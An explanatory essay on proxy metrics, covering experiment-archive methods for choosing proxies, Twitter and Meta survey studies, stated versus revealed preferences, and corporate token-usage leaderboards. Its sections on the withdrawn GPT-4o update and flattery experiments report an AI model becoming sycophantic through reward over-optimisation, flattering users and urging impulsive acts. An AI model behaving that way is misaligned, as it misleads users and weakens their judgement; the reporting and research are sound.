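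That north star, profit, is very noisy. Its reliability, the share of variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between experiments, is 0.104, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. The median candidate proxy has a reliability of 0.759. Provenzano found that the north star's reliability was at least 0.976 in the simulations that Bibaut and colleagues used to test their correction.

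The archive also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because an experiment with an unusually large effect on the proxy affects the fitted line much more than an ordinary one. For the median candidate proxy, the 262 experiments are equivalent to about ten equally influential ones. For 88 per cent of candidates, the most influential experiment was one of the same two.

A two-candidate example from the study explains why an exact correction can then make the ranking worse:

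| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance of true effects with the north star | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance, on average | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy. Its lead is 0.8 before correction and 0.2 after subtracting the exact sampling-error term. But the observed covariances vary by chance because they come from a limited number of experiments, and the subtraction does not remove that variation. If the observed gap typically differs from its average by 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right 98 per cent of the time and the corrected one 69 per cent. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many experiments to be as reliable as the uncorrected one.

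This works only because the shared error favours the better candidate. If A's sampling-error covariance were 0.4 and B's were 1.0, the observed covariances would average 1.4 and 1.8. B would look better however many experiments the company ran, so the correction would be essential. Bibaut and colleagues use clickbait as an example of this kind of conflict.

To find out which case applied, Provenzano needed a measure of agreement free of shared error. The study randomly splits the customers in each experiment into two halves, estimates the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on profit in the other, then swaps the halves and repeats. Because the halves contain different people, chance errors in one are unrelated to those in the other. Apart from chance, any agreement across experiments should come from true effects.

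The candidates with the most strongly correlated sampling errors also tended to have the highest split-sample agreement. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of candidates, was 0.65, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.43 to 0.80. So on this platform, metrics that correlate with profit across customers also tend to correlate with it across experiments. But the interval is too narrow, because the 55 combinations all reuse the same 14 metrics. Among the 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90, so the evidence for the central claim is only suggestive.

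Provenzano then tested the corrections in two ways. The first was a simulation modelled on the archive, in which the correct order is known and every correction receives the exact sampling-error covariance. The second used real experiments, with each method ranking the candidate proxies on half of the archive. The other half gave the average profit effect of the changes that would have been approved using each proxy, and a method's score was the rank correlation between its ranking and those averages. The approval decisions and the profit measurements used data from different customers.

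| Treatment of the shared error | Pairs in the right order (simulation) | Score on held-out experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it, but adjust for noise in the proxy | 85% | 0.286 |
| Keep it, with no correction | 82% | 0.249 |
| Remove part of it | 79% | 0.213 |
| Remove all of it, using the slope from Bibaut and colleagues | 73% | 0.211 |
| Remove all of it and rescale | 64% | 0.124 |
| Use only the correlation of sampling errors | 79% | 0.305 |

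The first five methods come in the same order on both tests. The method in the last row ignores the measured effects and ranks proxies by how closely they correlate with profit across customers. Surprisingly, it did best on the held-out experiments, though it scored only 0.305.

The simulation also confirms that the corrections work when the shared error is uninformative. With that error set to zero, the uncorrected method falls from 82 to 60 per cent, below the slope from Bibaut and colleagues at about 72. More data would also favour correction, since with unlimited experiments, removing all the shared error and rescaling would order every pair correctly, compared with 91 per cent for no correction. At this north star's reliability, the Netflix slope had not overtaken the uncorrected method with 1,000 experiments, but at a reliability of 0.60 it was ahead with 262 experiments.

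The study covers one platform, and its north star metric is short-term profit. On the held-out experiments, no correction differed from the uncorrected method by a statistically significant amount, so the evidence there is the overall order of the methods. Results were also mixed when Provenzano ranked candidates in one part of the business and scored them in another.

The Netflix and Zalando findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A team that wants to estimate how much retention will rise with a gain in the proxy should correct for shared error, since the raw slope can be far too steep. A team that wants to pick the best of 69 candidates should first run the split-sample check, and be wary of heavy corrections if its north star metric is noisy and a few tests dominate its archive. Either team should evaluate its choice on customers it didn't use to make decisions. When Provenzano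 used the same customers for both, the uncorrected method's score rose spuriously from 0.249 to 0.562.

### Agreement in sign, and reversals within groups

A company that launches every change with a positive proxy effect mainly needs that effect to have the same sign as the long-term effect. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores a proxy partly on the correlation between its effects and the long-term effects, and partly on the share of tests in which the two have the same sign. The score also includes fragility, which is how often the proxy's effect within a group of users has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect. A proxy that is right on average might still have the wrong sign among new users, for example.

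Amudala built 80 simulated tests from two public datasets, one on advertising and one on short videos. The best proxies had the right sign in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests. Fragility was 13 per cent for advertising and 68 per cent for video. On both datasets, the combined score led to the same choice of proxy as correlation alone.

The high agreement in sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because the long-term outcome improved in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests. A company that launched everything without looking at a proxy would have done equally well. The advertising tests are also random slices of a single trial, so their true effects should be practically identical. The correlation of 0.42 between the estimated effects in those slices must therefore come almost entirely from shared sampling error, as it would in an archive of tests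 whose changes had no effect.

Fragility is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not identify who was harmed. In the earlier example of reminder e-mails, Amudala's method would flag the casual users, because their visits rose while average satisfaction fell, but not the regular users, who visited less and accounted for the whole drop in satisfaction. Comparing the proxy with the long-term outcome within each group would reveal the harm to regular users, if the groups were large enough.

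In *proxymate*, Meta researchers Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts which customers will fail to pay, an outcome that otherwise takes more than 60 days to observe. Across 22 past experiments with 27 treatment groups, the predicted and actual effects had the same sign in 23 groups, or 85 per cent. With so few groups, the underlying rate could plausibly lie between 66 and 96 per cent. The predicted effects accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the actual effects, though shared sampling error may have contributed to that. Meta decided to use the model to judge whether an effect is positive but not how large it is. Darmon and colleagues slightly altered the published figures to protect confidential data, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

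They also report six uses of their method at Meta, in two of which the company rejected every candidate. One of those two concerned scams on a messaging service, where experts had mostly reviewed accounts that the company had already flagged. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble all accounts, the three candidates caught only 17 to 32 per cent of scams.

### Why intervals based on a proxy are too narrow

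Suppose a model predicts that a change will raise long-term revenue by 1.0 per cent, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. But it covers only the uncertainty from sampling users, because it is calculated as if the predicted revenue were the actual revenue. With enough users, the interval would shrink almost to a point even if the predictions were badly wrong.

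Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, use past experiments to estimate the missing uncertainty. For each experiment they subtract the measured effect on the long-term outcome from the measured effect on the proxy. The average of these differences is the proxy's typical bias. Their variance, minus the part that sampling error explains, shows how much the bias changes from one experiment to the next. The adjusted interval is

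proxy effect − average bias ± 1.96 × √(sampling variance + variance of the bias).

If the model has overstated revenue effects by 0.3 points on average, and that bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the new interval is centred on 0.7 and runs from −0.4 to 1.8, so the gain that looked certain could be a loss. Adding users cannot narrow the interval below about 2 points, because it doesn't make the bias more predictable.

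The researchers tried this on a collection of Meta's long-term experiments, checking how often the proxy's interval overlapped with the interval for the actual outcome. This is an easy test to pass, since two independent 95 per cent intervals of equal width for the same quantity overlap more than 99 per cent of the time. The unadjusted proxy intervals overlapped only 68 per cent of the time, and the adjusted ones 100 per cent. But the adjustment increased the average width of the proxy intervals from 1.2 to 2.9 times that of the intervals for the actual outcome. A company using this proxy gets an answer sooner than it would by waiting for the actual outcome, but the answer is much less precise.

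Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues point out that the adjustment cannot correct for a new case in which the proxy relates to the outcome differently than it did in past cases. The adjustment also needs a reasonable number of past cases. Darmon and colleagues consider such comparisons unreliable with fewer than five.

### New incentives and the choice of north star

When a company announces that a proxy will decide launches, the kind of experiment its teams run changes. Suppose a music service has an archive of tests of better recommendations, in which each 1 per cent gain in likes went with a 0.1 per cent gain in retention. If a team then raises likes by 20 per cent by making the like button bigger, the old relation implies a 2 per cent gain in retention, but retention may not rise at all. Correcting for shared error would not reveal the problem, because the old relation between true effects was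 real. The wider interval would not reveal it either, unless earlier teams had tried similar tricks.

Tripuraneni and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the true effects in the next test come from the same distribution as those in past tests. Teams weaken this assumption when they design changes to raise the proxy. To check for this, a company could use holdouts to measure the north star for a random sample of the changes it approves, then compare how the proxy related to the north star before and after the company began using the proxy to decide launches. None of these studies makes that comparison, so none tests whether a proxy remains reliable under the pressure that Goodhart and Campbell described.

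Comparing a proxy with the north star across past experiments also doesn't test whether the north star itself reflects customers' benefit. If a retailer makes its returns policy harder to find, completed orders may rise, and so may profit over the next four weeks. The analysis would count this as evidence that completed orders are a good proxy, even though customers are worse off. To test a proxy against customers' benefit, the company would need a record of that benefit from past experiments, such as survey answers from users in both groups.

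## What users say compared with what they do

A company can ask its users how much they benefit from its product. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their behaviour. A survey answer is usually a closer measure of benefit than a click, but it is still a proxy and can fail in the same ways once a company optimises for it.

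### An audit of Twitter's timeline

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people on Twitter wanted to see the tweets its algorithm picked for them. In early 2023 the algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, which included replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

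That February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order. For each tweet they said whether they wanted to see others like it, which emotions its author expressed, and how it made them feel.

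| Engagement timeline compared with chronological timeline | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The differences are in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement timeline would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological timeline about 52 per cent of the time, or 45 per cent if both were political. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement timeline, but users rated its tweets only slightly higher overall and rated its political tweets lower.

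The tweets the algorithm picked made readers feel more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness (0.12 standard deviations). The political tweets it picked left readers with a worse opinion of the other political side.

Participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. They answered several questions about each of about twenty tweets, so some probably got tired. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and the random order spread any remaining carelessness over both timelines. Fatigue is therefore more likely to have shrunk the differences between the timelines than to have created them.

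A harder problem is that the chronological timeline isn't a neutral baseline. The algorithm influences whom people follow and what authors choose to write, so some of its effects are present in both timelines. The audit also recorded only immediate reactions. Separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. The audit covers Twitter's ranking in February 2023, before the site became X that July, so it isn't evidence about the feed X shows today.

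### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline, and they made readers happier.

However, the calmer timeline that participants had chosen became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side, so it also challenged them less. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

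This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible answers. If someone says "yes" to 13 tweets, three have to be dropped, and the first version chose those at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, that hostility fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. But the tie-break reflects the researchers' view of what is good for public debate, and the participants did not ask for it.

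The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. Polite tweets from political opponents may have been too rare for anyone to choose. A real service, by contrast, has far more posts than it could ask users about, so it has to predict their answers.

### Predicting survey answers at Meta

In January 2026, Meta described how it does this for Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Each day it asks a random share of viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers from inputs that include the main ranking system's predictions of engagement. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

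Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to infer interests. Precision, the share of videos labelled as a match that users agreed were a match, rose from 48.3 to 63.2 per cent. Recall, the share of true matches that the system found, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 per cent. Together with the accuracy figures Meta gives (59.5 and 71.5 per cent), these numbers imply that about 39 per cent of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. For every 1,000 videos, that means roughly:

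| | Old rules | Survey model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos labelled as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Correct labels among these | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were not much better than guessing, since 39 per cent of videos picked at random would have matched. Always predicting no match would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model is clearly better, though more than a third of its positive labels are wrong.

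In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. The proxy and users' stated interest improved together, which would make sense if the old system was missing niche videos that people would both enjoy and engage with. But the survey score was only one input to a ranking that still relied heavily on engagement, so the test doesn't show what would happen if engagement and stated interest seriously conflicted.

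All these figures are Meta's own, and its post gives neither margins of error nor the length of the test. If the test ratings came from the same question used to train the model, their rise shows that the model worked as intended, but not that users benefited in ways the question doesn't cover.

### How the wording changes the answer

Small differences in a question can determine whether it is useful. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries. Different people answered each question immediately after a video. The researchers then tested whether the answer helped a model predict if the person would return the next day. The model already had extensive data on each person's past and same-day activity.

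| Question added to the model | Number of answers | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How well does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the first question made a significant difference, even though average answers to it correlated fairly well with answers to the other two (0.63 and 0.58).

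The first question asks people whether they will come back, and the researchers scored it by whether they did, so its score doesn't show that it is the best measure of value. Someone who opens the app out of habit every evening, and wishes they didn't, could truthfully answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question predicts return visits poorly but may be closer to what users would call a benefit.

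The platform factored predicted answers to the first question into its ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026, or about one extra session for every 3,300. "Not interested" reports fell by 2.6 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a test this short doesn't establish any longer-run value to users.

They also point out that a question about a single video doesn't cover the rest of the session. A viewer might rate each of sixty videos as worth the time and still regret spending an hour watching them. The two-selves model describes this kind of regret, which averaging the ratings of single videos would not reveal. Asking about the whole session would help, but every additional question makes people more likely to skip the survey or answer it carelessly.

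### People who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. This can make a change look like an improvement when it isn't, even in a randomised experiment. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two versions of an app, and in both groups 600 like the version they see and 400 dislike it.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from people who like it | 60 | 60 |
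| Answers from people who dislike it | 40 | 20 |
| Satisfaction according to the survey | 60% | 75% |

With the new version, half of the dissatisfied people who would have answered the satisfaction question close the app before it appears. Measured satisfaction rises by 15 percentage points, although nobody is more satisfied.

Both Meta projects weight survey responses to correct for non-response, much as inverse-propensity weighting corrects clicks for exposure. Bakhshi and colleagues chose weights that made respondents resemble everyone surveyed in age, region, activity and time on the platform. This works if dissatisfied people answer less often only because of these traits, for example because most of them are new users. It fails if satisfied and dissatisfied people with the same traits answer at different rates, and the platform can't check that without knowing what non-respondents think.

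### Accurate predictions and satisfied viewers

Researchers usually compare recommendation systems offline, by hiding some of the ratings or choices in a stored dataset and checking how well each system predicts them. In *What Are We Optimizing For?*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024) asked whether systems that do well on such tests also satisfy people. They compared four deep-learning models from a leaderboard for accuracy on film ratings with two older methods. Their participants were 445 active users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by academics. Each participant rated four personalized lists of 12 films, three from the deep-learning models and one from an older method, on scales from 1 to 5.

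| Method | Type | Satisfaction | Accuracy as users perceived it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVD | Older | 3.50 | 3.28 |
| NCF | Deep learning | 3.46 | 3.21 |
| User-based filtering | Older | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| GLocal-K | Deep learning | 3.14 | 2.88 |
| SSE-PT | Deep learning | 3.13 | 2.82 |
| BERT4Rec | Deep learning | 3.12 | 2.81 |

SVD, an older method that describes each user and film with a short list of numbers, came first. Of the four deep-learning models from the leaderboard, NCF did about as well as SVD and the other three did clearly worse. User-based filtering, an older method that recommends what similar people liked, did about as badly as those three, so the results don't show that older methods are better.

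The study is also weaker evidence against offline accuracy than it first appears. The researchers trained the models on new data but kept the settings that had worked best on the leaderboard's dataset, so some of the models may have predicted poorly this time. The last column fits that explanation, because the lists that satisfied people least also seemed least accurate to them. The study still shows that a high place on a leaderboard doesn't guarantee satisfied users on another dataset.

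Only 14 per cent of the people who received the survey answered it, so the average scores are an unreliable guide to all MovieLens users. The comparison between methods is somewhat more reliable, because each respondent rated several of them, so someone who tends to give high or low ratings affects more than one method's score.

Sun and colleagues also asked people what they wanted from a recommender. Of the 294 who replied, 52 mentioned only accuracy, and 54 wanted both accuracy and films they didn't already know. An offline test can't easily measure how well a recommender suggests unfamiliar films, because it checks predictions against films people have already found and rated.

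### The feed people think they should want

People may also answer as the person they would like to be. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 19 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with those sources any more than with unreliable ones.

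The researchers then interviewed 20 participants, who each built a news feed for one of three fictional people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds put reliable sources near the top and resembled a feed ranked by engagement even less than random feeds did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying, though four built something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable.

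The interviews are more useful for understanding the gap than for estimating how common it is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't show one. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that kind of content one coin or none. Spreading ten coins evenly over eight posts would leave most posts with one coin each, so even a person with no strong objection to low-quality news could qualify.

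Kim and colleagues used fictional people partly to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The drawback is that people may recommend news to others that they wouldn't read themselves, since many people sincerely believe a balanced feed is good but don't enjoy reading one. This might explain why these feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement feed did, whereas Twitter users who rated tweets for themselves preferred to see less from the other side.

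### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Rating buttons are a much quicker kind of survey. ChatGPT users can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that it had trained partly on these ratings. Within days the company withdrew the update because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

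OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Training made the model produce more of whatever users favoured, a case of reward-model over-optimisation in which the proxy was the opinions of real users.

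Before the release, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

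The A/B test could hardly have detected the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The company had just used the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in training. If users overrate flattery, a model that flatters more will do better in both training and the test. The testers' unease was vaguer but more informative, because they judged the answers by a different standard.

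We can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and names other possible causes, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. The account is still valuable because a company rarely explains publicly how it relied on its own measurements and made a bad decision. OpenAI now says it will block a release based on testers' judgements even when A/B tests look good.

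In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a line the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a piece of the same title. The company also acknowledged that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both how much people like flattering answers and what such answers do to them. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

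In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. For a random half of them, the researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified. For the others, it treated them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version

- rated its answers as 9 per cent better
- were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions
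- thought themselves more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale
- were less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point.

They were also no less likely than the other group to call the model objective or fair, so they were not knowingly rewarding a compliment in their ratings.

This design compares flattery with criticism, so part of the difference may come from people who became more apologetic because a model told them they had behaved badly. The researchers also chose fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment shows that people prefer a model that takes their side and that the model's stance affects their intentions. It doesn't show how a flattering model compares with an impartial one, or whether anybody's relationship suffered. A later version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports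 the same general result from three experiments with 2,405 people.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing comparison with a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one study, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging models, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering model received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with 33 per cent in an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice.

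In a longer study, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to one of the three models or to no AI at all. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering model were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that feeling understood so easily by the model made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison.

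The effect is small, and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory. The measure is also a survey question, so this evidence that approval can mislead relies on a second kind of self-report. Still, the two questions cover different things, and a company that asked only about the chatbot would have seen that people felt better after each conversation but missed the change in how they felt about everyone else.

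A further study by the same team, with 1,099 people, supports the doubt about comparing flattery with criticism. After a single conversation, the flattering model did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral model did. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results. But it suggests that the harm from a single flattering conversation, compared with an impartial one, is smaller than those results might suggest.

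### Whether considered answers deserve more weight

The case for trusting stated preferences is that people have thought about them. Someone who scrolls for an hour and then calls it a waste of time has presumably thought about it more carefully afterwards than while scrolling. If utility means benefit by a person's own standard, that person's verdict should count for a great deal.

People can put less thought into what they say than into what they do. A thumbs-up takes a second and often comes straight after a pleasing answer, while people may think for weeks before cancelling a subscription. The amount of thought behind a response matters more than whether it is a statement or an action. Users' ratings of GPT-4o were stated preferences, but they were more like clicks than interview answers because they took so little thought.

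Stated preferences can also be biased, even when people think carefully about them. In earlier research on Facebook, ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues found that it showed people more content from their own political group. This may be because people see favouring their own race as a fault to correct, but consider favouring their own party good judgement.

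People also have to know enough to answer. A viewer is the best judge of whether a film was boring, but someone who has just described a quarrel to a chatbot can't easily judge whether its advice was fair, because neither of them has heard the other side. The two young adults who wanted trustworthy news but couldn't recognise it had the same problem. A company should ask users about what they can judge and measure the rest another way, such as by checking whether the quarrel was closer to being resolved a month later.

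When users' behaviour conflicts with their considered answers about something they can judge, the answers deserve more weight, particularly if users repeat them later. Answering takes little effort, though, so a service could also let people act on their answers. Users who say they want fewer angry political posts could get a setting that removes most of them. Their answer was probably sincere if they keep the setting on for months. If they switch it off after a week, the service should ask why before concluding that they wanted the angry posts all along.

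## Usage counts and costs as targets in organisations

An employer that pays for an AI tool wants to know whether its staff do better work with it. That is hard to measure, but the supplier's records show exactly how much each person has used the tool. In early 2026, employees at several technology companies began competing in usage rankings.

The rankings count tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) puts a token at about three quarters of a word. Someone typing questions into a chatbot uses thousands a day. An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to work through a task, uses far more. In The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, a reprinted New York Times column, the start-up founder Ege Erdil says that one agent running continuously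 uses 700 million tokens a week. An employee can therefore greatly raise a token count by leaving agents running overnight.

### The rankings at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest AI users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the ranking went offline two days after the news site The Information revealed it. Amazon employees built a similar ranking, KiroRank. Amazon had also set a goal for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week.

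Some of what the press reported has a company's confirmation, and some rests on people who did not give their names:

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| An employee built Meta's ranking and later took it down | Meta's statement to Fortune |
| Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days | The Information's report on the dashboard |
| Some Meta staff ran agents for hours to raise their totals | Press reports that name nobody |
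| Amazon retired KiroRank | An Amazon spokesperson |
| Amazon staff gave agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking | Anonymous employees, in the Financial Times |
| Amazon's managers look at the totals | One anonymous employee; officially, performance reviews ignore them |

The anonymous accounts of Amazon come from *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's reporting. They are credible because they fit Amazon's own behaviour. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. But nobody has published how many employees inflated their totals or what share of the tokens they wasted.

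Reports also disagree about the 281 billion tokens attributed to Meta's top user. Gizmodo presents the figure as the person's total for the 30 days, while Munis writes that the person "averaged" 281 billion but does not say over what period. The 30-day reading is almost certainly right. At Erdil's rate, a 30-day total of that size would take about 94 agents running without a break, and it would be half a per cent of the company's tokens. A daily average of that size would take about 2,800 agents and be 14 per cent of the tokens. OpenAI's heaviest user reportedly processed 210 billion tokens in a week, or 30 billion a day.

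Munis calculates that 281 billion tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The real bill may have been much lower, because suppliers charge less for text their systems have already stored.

### From rewarding use to limiting it

By the summer, employers were more worried about the bills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart had begun to limit employees' use of AI. Uber had spent its annual budget for the programming tool Claude Code by April, and its chief operating officer said that the gains had not kept pace with the spending.

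A token limit controls costs, but it has the same flaw as the ranking if managers use it to judge whether people work well. An engineer whose agents save a week of work can exceed it, and so can one whose agents do nothing useful. Halving everyone's use would lower the bill, but managers still would not know which uses were worthwhile.

Amazon instead began to track "normalized deployments", which The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes as AI-generated code that is actually useful. In October, Amazon warned its engineers in published guidelines that token totals, adoption rates and numbers of code changes can all mislead, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. Amazon has set no limit on tokens. One of its senior engineers said that the company looks at "feature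 velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to running software.

The number of launches is a better measure of usefulness than the number of tokens used, and it is harder to increase quickly. But an engineer could still split one feature into three launches, and a launch counts the same whether customers love it or ignore it.

### The case for counting use

Defenders of the rankings argue that people must use a new tool before they can benefit from it. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* quotes Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, as saying that "we all should be tokenmaxxing", because what matters is whether employees have embraced AI. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the rankings a very cheap way to learn about new ways of working. He also pointed out that managers' older measures, such as lines of code, had faults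 too.

Orosz makes a good argument for recording whether people use a tool at all. A developer who has never opened it cannot have benefited, so a zero is informative. The difference between one billion and ten billion tokens is much less informative. Amazon's 80 per cent goal counts each developer at most once a week, so running an agent all night adds nothing to it, although a single pointless question would count. The argument also works best if managers treat the top of a ranking as a list of people to talk to. Once they reward high places, more of the people at the top will have learned only how to use tokens.

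Some executives treat heavy use as evidence of productivity. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

Without a comparison, Bosworth's example does not show how much the tokens contributed. Suppose heavy users complete 40 pieces of work a month and light users complete 20. If the heavy users already completed 38 before they had AI, it has added two pieces, not 20. Similarly, Uber's disappointment does not show that the tools failed to help, since its output might have been lower without them. Company records can show that spending rose and that some staff inflated their totals, but not what would have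 happened otherwise. That is harder to estimate when companies change their measures, tools and staff at the same time.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity through AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes a developer proposes to a program, and merging it adds them to the program.

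The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

That ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they first used the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 30 per cent and those co-workers' output rises by 10 per cent, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

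| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, as a multiple |
| --- | --- |
| April 2026 against early 2025, no adjustment | 2.09 |
| Same developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, with one adjustment for the period after the goal | 1.72 |
| The same, with a separate adjustment for every month | 1.46 |
| Average effect, using only developers who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison | 1.14 to 1.18 |

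He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46. The two estimates in the last row are lower partly because they average early and late months of use, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute growth caused by AI to the passage of time, which is plausible but hard to check. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

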